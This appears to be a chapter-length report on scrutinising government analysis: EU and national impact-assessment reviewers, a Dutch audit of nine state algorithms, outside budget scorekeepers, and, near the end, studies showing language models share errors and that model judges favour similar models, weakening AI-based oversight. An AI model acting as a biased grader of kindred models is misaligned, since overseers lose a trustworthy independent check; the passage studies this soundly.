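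The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board scores drafts at first submission, at resubmission, and again when the text goes to other departments, and it charts the average scores in its annual report for 2025. The chart compares earlier and later versions of the same documents, but the Board scores them all, so an improvement might only mean that departments have learned what the Board likes to read. The sample can also be very small. According to the Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026), the Board scrutinised only three impact assessments in 2024, an election year, and declined to draw conclusions from them.

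National reviewers report very different results. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) counts only 6 of 122 assessments since 2023 as unfit for purpose. That figure describes assessments after the committee's scrutiny, so it could reflect either real improvement or a low bar. In Sweden, the Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable assessments fell from about 60 percent in recent years to 41 percent in 2025, when the council issued a record 252 opinions. Years of review evidently don't guarantee that departments keep up their standards.

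A better test would compare predictions with what happened. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) did this for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The government had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. For the environmental and workplace safety rules in the sample, overestimates and underestimates of cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were closer in number. Much of the error in the totals came from misjudging how much a rule would achieve, which suggests that the estimated benefits may have been too high as well. Checking the arithmetic of such a forecast would not tell a reviewer that fewer factories than expected will comply.

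None of this evidence separates the effect of review from other influences on an analysis. Order 14215 offers an unusual chance to do so, because researchers could score the independent agencies' analyses from before and after OIRA began reviewing them. The comparison would still be messy because the manual and the administration changed at almost the same time. On present evidence, reviewers can get departments to fill gaps and correct contradictions, but it is much less clear that they make forecasts more accurate.

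### Ways around the reviewer

A reviewer of impact assessments can do little about a proposal that doesn't have one. According to the Council's figures, the Commission made 116 proposals under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in 2025, and only 38 (33 percent) came with an impact assessment, compared with an average of 47 percent since 2014. Some proposals are minor or technical and don't need one. But assessments are supposed to be the general rule for proposals in the Commission's annual work programmes, and only 23 of the 48 such proposals made in 2025 had one.

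Much of the gap came from the "omnibus" packages, which each amend several laws at once to reduce the burden on business. The first ten had no impact assessments. Some national governments told the Council that they could understand skipping assessments for pure simplification, but that the packages also contained new policy whose costs they couldn't properly judge.

The Commission defended skipping impact assessments on grounds of urgency, which its rules accept but do not define. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, examined three such cases: the first omnibus, which cut companies' sustainability duties, a package on migrant smuggling, and changes to farm policy. *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) records that the grounds for urgency ranged from the leadership's changing priorities to farmers'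 protests. The Ombudsman argued that so broad a reading would make any situation urgent if the Commission's political leaders decided it was. She found that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the first omnibus. In the farming case, the Ombudsman had reported in November 2025, it published its supporting evidence only after the EU had approved the law.

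The Commission insisted that it had objective reasons to hurry, but it agreed to record and explain future exemptions. In April 2026 it set out new arrangements in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026):

| Type of proposal | What the Commission prepares | What the Board does |
|---|---|---|
| Major new law or revision | Full impact assessment | Gives a graded opinion |
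| Targeted change to an existing law | More limited impact assessment | Makes recommendations, without a grade |
| Urgent, with significant effects | Impact assessment where feasible | Makes recommendations, without a grade |
| Extremely urgent, with a commissioner's exemption | Short analysis, up to three months after adopting the proposal | No review |

The Commission says that the Board will see more proposals this way, including some that would previously have escaped it. One early case gives this some support. A tax omnibus did get an impact assessment, and in May 2026 the Board gave it an ungraded opinion, marked "Not qualified" (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation*, 2026).

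The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objects in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Board can't review whether a claim of urgency is justified, even though urgency determines how much scrutiny a proposal gets. The Commission's criteria for urgency still include "political context", which the Ombudsman said was too vague when she closed her inquiry in June 2026. She was also not convinced that the changes would stop urgent procedures from becoming normal. RegWatchEurope, a network of national reviewers, wants a stricter definition of urgency and a follow-up study of every omnibus. Alemanno and the network have the better argument, because a department shouldn't be able to get lighter scrutiny by describing its own proposal as urgent.

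Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. In a case Amazon brought over the EU's Digital Services Act, the General Court held in November 2025 that legislators don't need an impact assessment in every circumstance and aren't bound by its findings when they have one. Even over-optimistic economic assumptions would not be enough to show that the law was disproportionate.

The US has made exceptions for deregulation too. An October 2025 OMB memo gives OIRA less time to review the repeal of rules. It also presumes that repeals are exempt from some of the consultation and analysis that other executive orders require, and treats detailed justification and public comment as unnecessary where the argument is "purely legal", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. If a rule is unlawful, analysing its benefits won't change that. For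 other repeals the exemption makes little sense, because the public loses whatever the rule was achieving, and that loss should be counted just as a new burden on business would be.

Sometimes a review comes too late. The UK Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in April 2025, but the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) shows that the committee did not finish checking the impact assessment until that December. The government published it in January 2026.

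### Close to the president

Critics say that OIRA's economic review is a cover for political control. Order 14215 lends them support because its declared aim is presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch. An office with that job will find it hard to tell the president that a rule he favours rests on bad analysis. The scores from 2008 to 2010 fit this account, and so does how quickly a new president could replace the manual.

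OIRA's defenders can reply that agencies listen to it because of its position. An agency can ignore an outside economist and risk only some bad publicity, but it can't publish its rule if it ignores OIRA. OIRA also sees drafts while the agency can still change them. And voters elected the president, so there is nothing improper about his staff asking whether a rule serves his programme.

Both accounts are probably right, but about different rules. OIRA's position gives it power over an agency pursuing its own agenda and very little over one doing what the White House wants. In January 2026, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air, on the grounds that its earlier figures had implied too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defends the agency by arguing that the Clean Air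 Act requires it to set standards without weighing such benefits against industry's costs. But uncertainty is usually a reason to publish a range. In the Industrial Accelerator case, the European Board asked for sensitivity tests where estimates were doubtful, and at least an order of magnitude where the department couldn't put a money value on a benefit. A reviewer who works for the same president as the agency's head has little incentive to insist on the same.

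For the same reason, OIRA would be poorly placed to contest policy advice that a president's office produced with an AI system. It would be better suited to checking what agencies send to the White House.

### What to ask of an AI-written assessment

The Board's demands would apply almost unchanged to an assessment written by an AI system. A reviewer could ask what would happen without the measure, which alternatives the system considered, where each number came from, and how much the result changes when an important assumption does.

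Sources are the easiest part to check. A reviewer could refuse to read an assessment until every reference led to a real document that supported the claim, which would have caught the invented papers in the Australian and South African cases. Judging the evidence takes more work. The Board's 2025 annual report distinguishes observational data from opinion data and discusses the limits of opinion data. An AI system that summarises hundreds of consultation responses could easily report the costs companies fear from a rule as the costs it will impose.

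Alternatives are harder to check because an AI system can produce a dozen in seconds, including several meant only to make the preferred option look good. Officials also write weak alternatives for this purpose, but they rarely leave a complete record. An AI system can, so the reviewer should ask for the discarded drafts along with the instructions. The drafts might show that somebody ran the system thirty times and kept the most convenient answer.

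The review of sensitivity tests needs to change the most. An official who has to rerun a model under five different assumptions learns something about the model's weaknesses, but an AI system can write a fluent page on uncertainty even if nobody has rerun the model. The reviewing body should therefore ask for a model it can run, and choose for itself which assumptions to change. This would bring it closer to making a rival estimate, and it would need staff who could do the work.

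Written explanations will also be a weaker safeguard. In April 2026 the US Department of Transportation, which plans to draft rules with Gemini, adopted a procedure that requires either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why one isn't warranted, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). An official used to have to put some thought into such an explanation, but an AI system could write one for every rule.

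If a department can use AI to draft an assessment in days, urgency becomes a weaker excuse for publishing a proposal without one. The delay would then come from the review instead. Four weeks passed between the first Industrial Accelerator draft and the Board's meeting to discuss it, and the 2026 arrangements already give the Board more to read.

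## Auditing a system: how public auditors examine government algorithms

Reviewers such as OIRA and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board read what a department has written about its plans. Auditors compare a working programme or computer system with criteria they set in advance. They usually have a legal right to see records, so they can find out what a department does as well as what it writes.

A country's highest public auditor is called its supreme audit institution. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in the Netherlands it is the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). Each year the Court checks every ministry's annual report, which covers spending, management and policy results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). Dutch agencies now use algorithms to make millions of decisions a month, so the Court has begun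 to audit the algorithms too. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is one of the best-documented audits of this kind.

### Sixty-three questions

The Netherlands Court of Audit had first surveyed the field a year earlier, in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The report concluded that complex automation needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving it, and it introduced a framework of basic requirements for checking individual algorithms, which the government had lacked. The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that the Court also tested whether the framework was useful in practice.

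The Court uses "algorithm" to mean any set of rules and instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. This includes both decision trees that an official could work through by hand and software that learns from data.

The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), presents the framework as a list of risks, each with a question for the auditor. There are 8 questions about governance, 24 about the model and its data, 15 about privacy and 16 about IT management. Ethics, the fifth theme, has no questions of its own, but the Court links many of the other questions to ethical principles such as fairness and human autonomy.

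Auditors ask some technical questions, such as whether the developers kept the training data separate from the test data, since a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. They also ask whether the agency updates the model when the law changes, because a model built on last year's income limits will get some of this year's claims wrong. Many of their questions are mundane, such as whether employees lose their access when they leave.

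Only a few of the framework's questions concern the quality of the algorithm's answers, and most of those are about whether the agency measures it. An auditor can establish that an agency uses performance indicators and monitors the output. The framework doesn't set a minimum accuracy, and no single minimum would make sense for both parking fines and medical checks.

Other audit offices have written similar guides. GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have published a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which covers a model from its data and development through to daily use.

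### Nine algorithms

The Court looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to misuse. It left out pilots and systems no longer in use. Because it chose algorithms by risk, its results don't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would pass.

| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Met the requirements | Main problems |
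|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps judge whether someone is medically fit to drive | Yes | |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Warns municipalities about possible errors in welfare payments | Yes | |
| Enterprise agency | Rates the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | No | IT management |
| Benefits department | Helps assess housing benefit claims | No | IT management |
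| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | No | IT management |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Outsourcing, privacy, IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourcing, IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Bias checks, privacy, IT management |

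Seven of the nine were technically simple. The passport software, which recognises images, and the police system, which learns from data, were more complex, and both failed. Neither made decisions on its own, so the Court did not examine a complex system that also decided cases.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to supply documents as proof. They also interviewed staff. At least two auditors rated each safeguard effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then discussed the rating with the whole team. The auditors sent each organisation their findings and reassessed them after hearing its reply. For example, the draft report claimed that the identity office had no public privacy policy, and the Court deleted the sentence when the office produced one.

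An ineffective safeguard counted as a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced that risk. One high risk on an important element was enough to fail an algorithm, so the six failures are quite different from one another. A headline that two-thirds of the algorithms failed makes the results sound more uniform than they were.

The auditors mainly judged whether each organisation had its algorithm under control. They saw most of the models and could outline how these worked, but the published method doesn't include running the algorithms on test cases.

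### What went wrong

The most common problem was access control. Six organisations couldn't show that only the staff who needed access to the data and the code had it. Someone who can alter the code for housing benefit can alter who gets paid. The problem isn't specific to algorithms, and the Court had reported similar weaknesses across the government's IT for years.

The passport case is more relevant to AI advice. The identity office had hired a company to develop and manage its photo software, but the contract did not clearly specify how the algorithm should work. The office did not know which features of a photo the software used. It could not check whether the software still worked properly, or whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

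In October 2022 the government told the lower house of parliament, in answers printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), that the software checks whether the head is large enough and centred in the frame and whether the eyes are level. An official inspects the photo first, then sees the software's advice and decides. The office lacked insight into this fairly simple tool because of a bad contract. A ministry that rents a large language model from an AI company could write a much better contract and still not understand how the model reaches its conclusions.

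The police algorithm uses past crime to predict where crime will happen next. If officers watched certain neighbourhoods more closely in the past, they will have recorded more crime there, and the system may send them back. The police had not checked for this kind of bias. They had also collected nationality data that they never used in the calculations.

The justice minister defended the police, pointing out that the crime data came mainly from reports by the public, so police behaviour had less influence on it. The Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and most of the others existed but were poorly documented. The justice inspectorate had also read the system's code in 2021 and found it clear.

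Part of this defence is fair, since an undocumented safeguard is better than none. The code is weaker evidence, because clear code lets an inspector see what a program does with its data but not whether the data are skewed. They could be skewed if, for example, people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to report crimes. The police could have checked by comparing the predictions for different areas with what happened there.

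The Justice Ministry also questioned the verdict on the migration directorate's tool. It called the tool a simple search function that returns a percentage match and leaves the conclusion to officials, and it saw no way for bias to arise. That seems too confident, because a tool that compares personal details could easily work less well for people whose names officials spell in several ways. The ministry nonetheless promised to analyse the tool's impact.

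### The right result, or just the right controls?

The enterprise agency's algorithm handled more money than any other whose results the audit and the parliamentary answers describe in detail. It helped the agency process 722,000 requests and pay out more than €8 billion in pandemic support. The algorithm compared each business's claims with information the government already had, such as the business's tax returns. It approved low-risk applications automatically but could not reject any on its own. It passed high-risk applications to an official, with advice on what to look for.

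This is a sensible form of human oversight, but it covers only refusals. An official reviews each one, and the business can object if she gets it wrong. Nobody reviews automatic approvals, and a business that receives too much money has little reason to complain.

The agency used its experience to improve later versions of the algorithm, but it had not properly analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The Algemene Rekenkamer therefore concluded that nobody could say whether the agency was right to grant or refuse these applications. The government could say that the agency decided 49 percent of requests within a week and that it would have needed more than 400 extra specialists in the busiest weeks without the algorithm. Those are good reasons to use the algorithm in an emergency, but they don't show whether the agency's decisions were right.

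An algorithm could pass the audit without anyone knowing how often it was right. The Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm compares databases and warns municipalities when, for example, someone appears to receive welfare payments in two places. It met all the basic requirements. But when members of parliament asked how often municipalities followed up these warnings and how often the warnings were correct, the government replied that it had no figures.

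The Social Insurance Bank, by contrast, failed its audit because of weak IT controls, but the published findings include no cases of it paying anyone the wrong pension. The state secretary for digitisation, when asked about all of central government, knew of no incidents caused by poor IT management of algorithms. The driver testing office came closest to checking results directly. It regularly examined a sample of its algorithm's decisions and reported no defects.

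| Area | What an auditor can check | What remained unknown in the Dutch cases |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the data are complete, representative and lawfully held | Which features the passport software used |
| Performance | Whether the agency measures and monitors results | Whether the right businesses received support |
| Bias | Whether the agency compares results between groups | Whether some groups did worse, since most agencies hadn't checked |
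| Security | Who can change the code or see the data | Whether controls run by outside suppliers worked |
| Human oversight | Which cases reach an official, and whether people can object | How often municipalities acted on welfare warnings |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column were things the agencies themselves did not know. A legal right to see every record is of little help to auditors if nobody made the records they need. An agency that wants its AI system to be auditable has to decide what to log before it starts using the system.

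### What followed the audit

The Court cannot order an agency to switch off an algorithm, but it can publish its findings and send them to parliament, as it did in May 2022. The state secretary asked the departments' own IT and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit. They thought the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being, and she accepted this while the agencies worked on the problems.

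Several agencies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in its news release *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to contradict the state secretary's intentions. A member of parliament later cited the access problems at the six organisations in a motion recorded by the Tweede Kamer.

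By October 2022 the government was working on a compulsory register of algorithms, a new supervisor and a common set of rules for using them. It also admitted that it didn't know how many algorithms made automatic decisions or learned from data. These plans were slow to take effect. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They were using or had tested 433 systems, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of these systems, and only 5 percent of the systems appeared in the public register.

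The Court now audits three algorithms a year as part of its check on ministries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its report on the Justice Ministry's 2025 accounts has a section on iTrechter, another police algorithm. At this rate, though, the Court would need 40 years to cover the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024, so most systems will never have an audit this thorough.

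Stopping a bad algorithm also has drawbacks. From 2013 to 2020 the benefits department used a risk model to direct its limited staff to the claims most likely to contain errors, which they then checked by hand. The department rightly stopped using the model because it did not comply with privacy law, and the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But without the model, the same checks need more people.

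### Twelve countries compare notes

In March 2026 twelve European audit institutions published a parallel audit of their governments' use of AI, in which each institution examined the subject in its own country and they then compared results. They worked through EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. Israel's State Comptroller led the project, and the other institutions came from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

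EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) describes public authorities moving from AI pilots to full-scale use, including in systems that support decisions. Some countries were better prepared than others. They progressed faster when strategy, funding, data, skills and controls developed together, and stalled when one developed ahead of the others. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) identifies a shortage of specialists and unresolved security issues as the main obstacles. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) places Estonia roughly level with the other countries, which is a little surprising given its reputation for digital government.

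The study is mostly about national readiness, so it is less useful than the Dutch audit for working out how to check a particular system. But it suggests that many governments could not yet provide what such an audit needs. An auditor can't do much with an AI system if the department has no reliable controls and nobody who understands it. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) found in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* that audit offices are also short of technical expertise.

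Auditors face the same problem when they use AI themselves. Matanyahu Englman, the head of Israel's audit office and president of EUROSAI, has warned that an audit may not stand up legally if nobody can trace how an AI system reached its conclusions (State Comptroller of Israel, 2026). A minister who relies on AI policy advice should expect the same objection.

### An audited model recommends a pension reform

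Suppose a finance ministry uses a language model for policy advice, and a public auditor gives the system an excellent report. The system is secure and well documented, and it correctly answers 95 percent of the questions on an economics benchmark (a standard set of test questions, usually with known answers). The ministry then asks the model how to keep the state pension affordable, and it recommends raising the pension age by two years. How much more should a legislator trust that recommendation because of the audit?

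The Social Insurance Bank's algorithm also deals with pensions. It sets the amount of a Dutch state pension according to how many years someone has lived or worked in the Netherlands. An auditor can take a claim, count the years and work out what the algorithm should have paid, because the law determines the correct amount. The finance ministry, by contrast, uses its model to recommend what the law should be, so an auditor has no established correct pension age to check the recommendation against.

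The benchmark score is an average over the test questions, while the legislator has to judge one long piece of reasoning. If the recommendation depends on twenty judgments, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36 percent (0.95^20). That figure is too pessimistic as a measure of the advice, because some mistakes won't matter and others will cancel out. It may also be too optimistic, because the hardest judgments in pension policy don't resemble exam questions. For example, economists disagree about how many people in their sixties would work longer and how many would claim disability benefits instead, so a benchmark has no known answer to score against.

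An auditor may not be able to get around this by testing the model on past reforms with known results, because those results are probably in the model's training data. The Dutch framework includes a question about this problem, which statisticians call target leakage. It occurs when the information a model uses to make a prediction already contains the outcome. The auditor could use only reforms made after the model was trained, but there would be very few, and their most important effects would be decades away.

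The advice also depends on what the ministry asked. An official may have told the model to rule out tax increases, or given it an outdated population forecast. An audit of the system alone would miss either problem, as with the choice of baseline for the 2025 tax law. An auditor who also read the instructions would still need to know enough about pensions to recognise a bad instruction. Even if every forecast were right, the legislator would still have to decide whether current workers or future taxpayers should bear the cost.

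The legislator should give a benchmark score some weight, because a model that fails basic economics will probably give worse advice than one that passes, but only a little until there is some evidence that models with high scores also give better policy advice. Someone could object that this asks too much of an audit, since we trust a doctor partly because she has passed her exams and works in a well-run hospital, without checking her diagnosis ourselves. But hospitals have treated many patients with the same illness, so they can learn whether doctors with those qualifications tend to get it right. Countries reform their pensions rarely and in very different circumstances, so it is harder to learn whether models with high scores give good advice about pensions.

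She would learn much more from an audit that found problems. If the ministry couldn't say which version of the model produced the recommendation, or who could change its instructions, nobody could reproduce the advice, and she would have good reason to set it aside, however sensible it sounded. The passport office's experience suggests this could easily happen with a system from an outside supplier, whatever the law eventually requires of AI developers.

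The auditor can also run tests that don't require her to know the right answer. She could ask the model the pension question a hundred times, with small changes in wording that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model recommended a higher pension age in half the runs and higher contributions in the other half, the ministry shouldn't present either as the conclusion of its analysis. A consistent answer would be weaker evidence, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

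An auditor could also look at disagreements between the model and the staff. When a Dutch passport official accepts a photo against the software's advice, the government keeps the photo and the official's reason for 16 years. A finance ministry could keep the same kind of record whenever its economists rejected the model's advice. After a few years, an auditor could see whether the economists ever rejected it and how their own forecasts had turned out. But to judge the pension recommendation before the vote, the legislator would need someone with a separate pension model, who could use the ministry's logs to find where the two models disagreed.

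## Rival estimates: what competing scorekeepers add

Several groups outside government use their own models to estimate the effects of tax bills and publish the results alongside CBO's, so members of Congress already have other estimates to turn to.

### The outside scorekeepers

The economist Kent Smetters runs the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Its main model simulates households of different ages as they choose how much to work and save over their lives, knowing they could lose income or fall ill. The Budget Lab at Yale is newer and also models how government borrowing reduces investment. New India Abroad quotes the lab's president, Natasha Sarin, calling the 2025 reconciliation act "Robinhood in reverse", a kind of criticism that CBO's director would not make.

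The Tax Policy Center is a joint project of two Washington think tanks, the Urban Institute and Brookings. It calculates taxes for a large sample of households and estimates economy-wide effects separately. The Tax Foundation calls itself a nonpartisan educational nonprofit and argues for lighter taxes on investment. Its model estimates how a tax law changes the rewards for working and investing, and how large the economy would eventually become as a result.

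None of the four depends on Congress for its budget. They are funded by university money, grants and donations, which protects them from a hostile appropriations committee, though a disappointed donor could still withdraw support.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies is Britain's best-known outside scorekeeper. Much of its money comes from research grants, including public ones, and it has its own model of how taxes and benefits affect households. It also examines the parties' manifestos before elections, which the OBR can't do under its remit.

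### Five estimates of one law

The table shows what CBO and the four American groups estimated for the 2025 act, mostly as compiled by Tax Policy Center (2026). All the estimates use the current-law baseline.

| Scorekeeper | Conventional cost, without interest ($ billion) | Dynamic cost, without interest ($ billion) | Dynamic cost, with interest ($ billion) | Effect on GDP in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
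| CBO | 3,394 | 3,115 | 4,238 | +0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | 3,211 | 3,631 | – | −0.3% |
| Tax Foundation | 4,100 | 3,263 | 4,114 | +0.7% (long run) |
| Tax Policy Center | Uses CBO's | 3,127 | 4,207 | +0.5% |
| Yale Budget Lab | 3,062 | – | – | −0.2% |

Three of the groups put the dynamic cost with interest at about $4.2 trillion, within $124 billion of one another, but their totals are not three independent confirmations of that cost. The Tax Foundation started from a conventional cost about $700 billion higher than CBO's and then subtracted three times as much for economic growth, and the two differences happened to cancel. The Tax Policy Center's total is close to CBO's partly because it added its own estimate of the economic effects to CBO's conventional score.

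The scorekeepers disagree most about the effects of government borrowing. In the Tax Foundation's model, borrowing doesn't raise interest rates or crowd out private investment, because foreigners lend the money. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies* (Watson, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the act will raise output by 0.7 percent in the long run but Americans' incomes by only 0.2 percent, because foreign lenders will have a claim on part of the extra output.

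Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025) projects that borrowing will gradually shrink the country's stock of capital, which would be 8.3 percent smaller by 2054, with GDP 4.6 percent lower. The act also costs more in the first ten years once the model includes economic effects, even though people work longer hours. Low-paid workers, who pay low tax rates, do most of the extra work because they have lost benefits. High earners work slightly less because lower taxes let them afford to. Some people also cut their hours to requalify for Medicaid.

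Penn Wharton considers the current path of federal debt unsustainable, so its long-run projections also assume that a future value-added tax prevents a financial collapse. Congress has never passed such a tax. The assumption may be a reasonable way to make the model work, but readers could not guess it from the 4.6 percent figure.

Other differences come from assumptions about what taxpayers expected. JCT, the congressional tax staff, averages three models. In the first, people expect the 2017 tax cuts to end, so the extension surprises them and they work much more. In the other two, people partly expect the extension. According to McBride's *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*, an early House version of the bill raised GDP by an average of about 0.7 percent over the decade in the first model, compared with 0.4 percent when all three were averaged.

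The groups even disagree about which version of the bill was better for growth. In *The 2025 Budget Reconciliation Act Will Increase Debt*, Page (2025) estimates for the Tax Policy Center that the enacted law, which made the investment incentives permanent, will still be raising output after two decades, whereas the gains from the House version would have turned into losses within 25 years. Penn Wharton found the reverse, with GDP in 2054 down by 1.5 percent under the House bill and by 4.6 percent under the law. Some of the gap between Penn Wharton's two estimates may come from a change in its model, which now includes a risk that foreigners will become less willing to buy US debt. For a legislator choosing between the two drafts, this disagreement matters more than a few hundred billion dollars in the total, and a single score would not reveal it.

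Outside scorekeepers make mistakes too. The Tax Foundation first put the act's long-run effect on GDP at 1.2 percent, then cut the figure to 0.7 percent after finding that its model had understated how tax changes affect investment in housing. The Tax Policy Center corrected its estimate of the added debt from $4.5 trillion to $4.2 trillion. Both groups announced the corrections themselves, so these cases are better evidence of honesty than of rivals finding each other's errors.

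Rival scorekeepers are more useful when they explain why someone else's number is wrong. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers predicted that the Senate's draft would raise GDP by 4.6 to 4.9 percent within four years. McBride, the Tax Foundation's chief economist, points out that the council counted the bill's tax cuts for individuals but ignored many of its tax increases, which overstated the net cut by about a tenth. The council also left out the spending cuts when it estimated how much the bill would stimulate demand. A legislator can follow these objections without running a model, and they are more credible because the Tax Foundation generally favors tax cuts.

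### What an average can do

There is also a statistical argument for having several scorekeepers, which is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose n estimates each have an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is then:

s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The formula comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n². If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance falls to s²/n. If r is 1, the estimates all miss by the same amount and averaging does not reduce the variance.

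If four groups each produce an estimate with a standard deviation of $10 billion and their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of $5 billion. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is about $8.4 billion, only slightly better than one group's estimate. Adding more groups hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of about $7.7 billion.

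The formula also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If every group is too optimistic by $3 billion, so is their average.

Nobody can calculate r for the 2025 act, because it is one law and its effects are mostly in the future. But the groups share a lot of material. The Tax Foundation uses CBO's estimates of the spending cuts, and Penn Wharton uses them for most committees' provisions. In Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*, Smetters says that almost every group except his starts from CBO's baseline, and Richard Stern of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, compares the models to cars of the same make with different trim. Stern still thinks averaging them is useful, and it is, but less than you would expect from the number of groups.

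### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

An official who wants a second opinion on AI policy advice could ask one or two other companies' models. The value of those extra opinions also depends on how similar the models' errors are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33 percent. In a larger set with more options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Part of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer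 key, since two good models that both answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

Recent results support this conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 95 percent of the time.

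Forecasting is closer to policy advice than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula, averaging three such models reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8 percent, making them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging would not remove that bias.

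These are old models, and the correlation probably overstates how alike they are. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7. Averaging can't remove that kind of error, so the formula's warning still applies, but some of the 0.77 comes from unpredictable events rather than shared blind spots. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those correlations come from other research and may not be measured on the same kind of question.

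Using one model to grade another has a related problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers to test questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured the similarity of two models as:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If two models agree 80 percent of the time and their expected agreement is 60 percent, their similarity is 0.5. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the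 smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Some of this apparent favouritism may come from shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues explain that a model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when judging another model. Whatever the cause, a ministry can't get an independent check simply by buying the checker from a different company.

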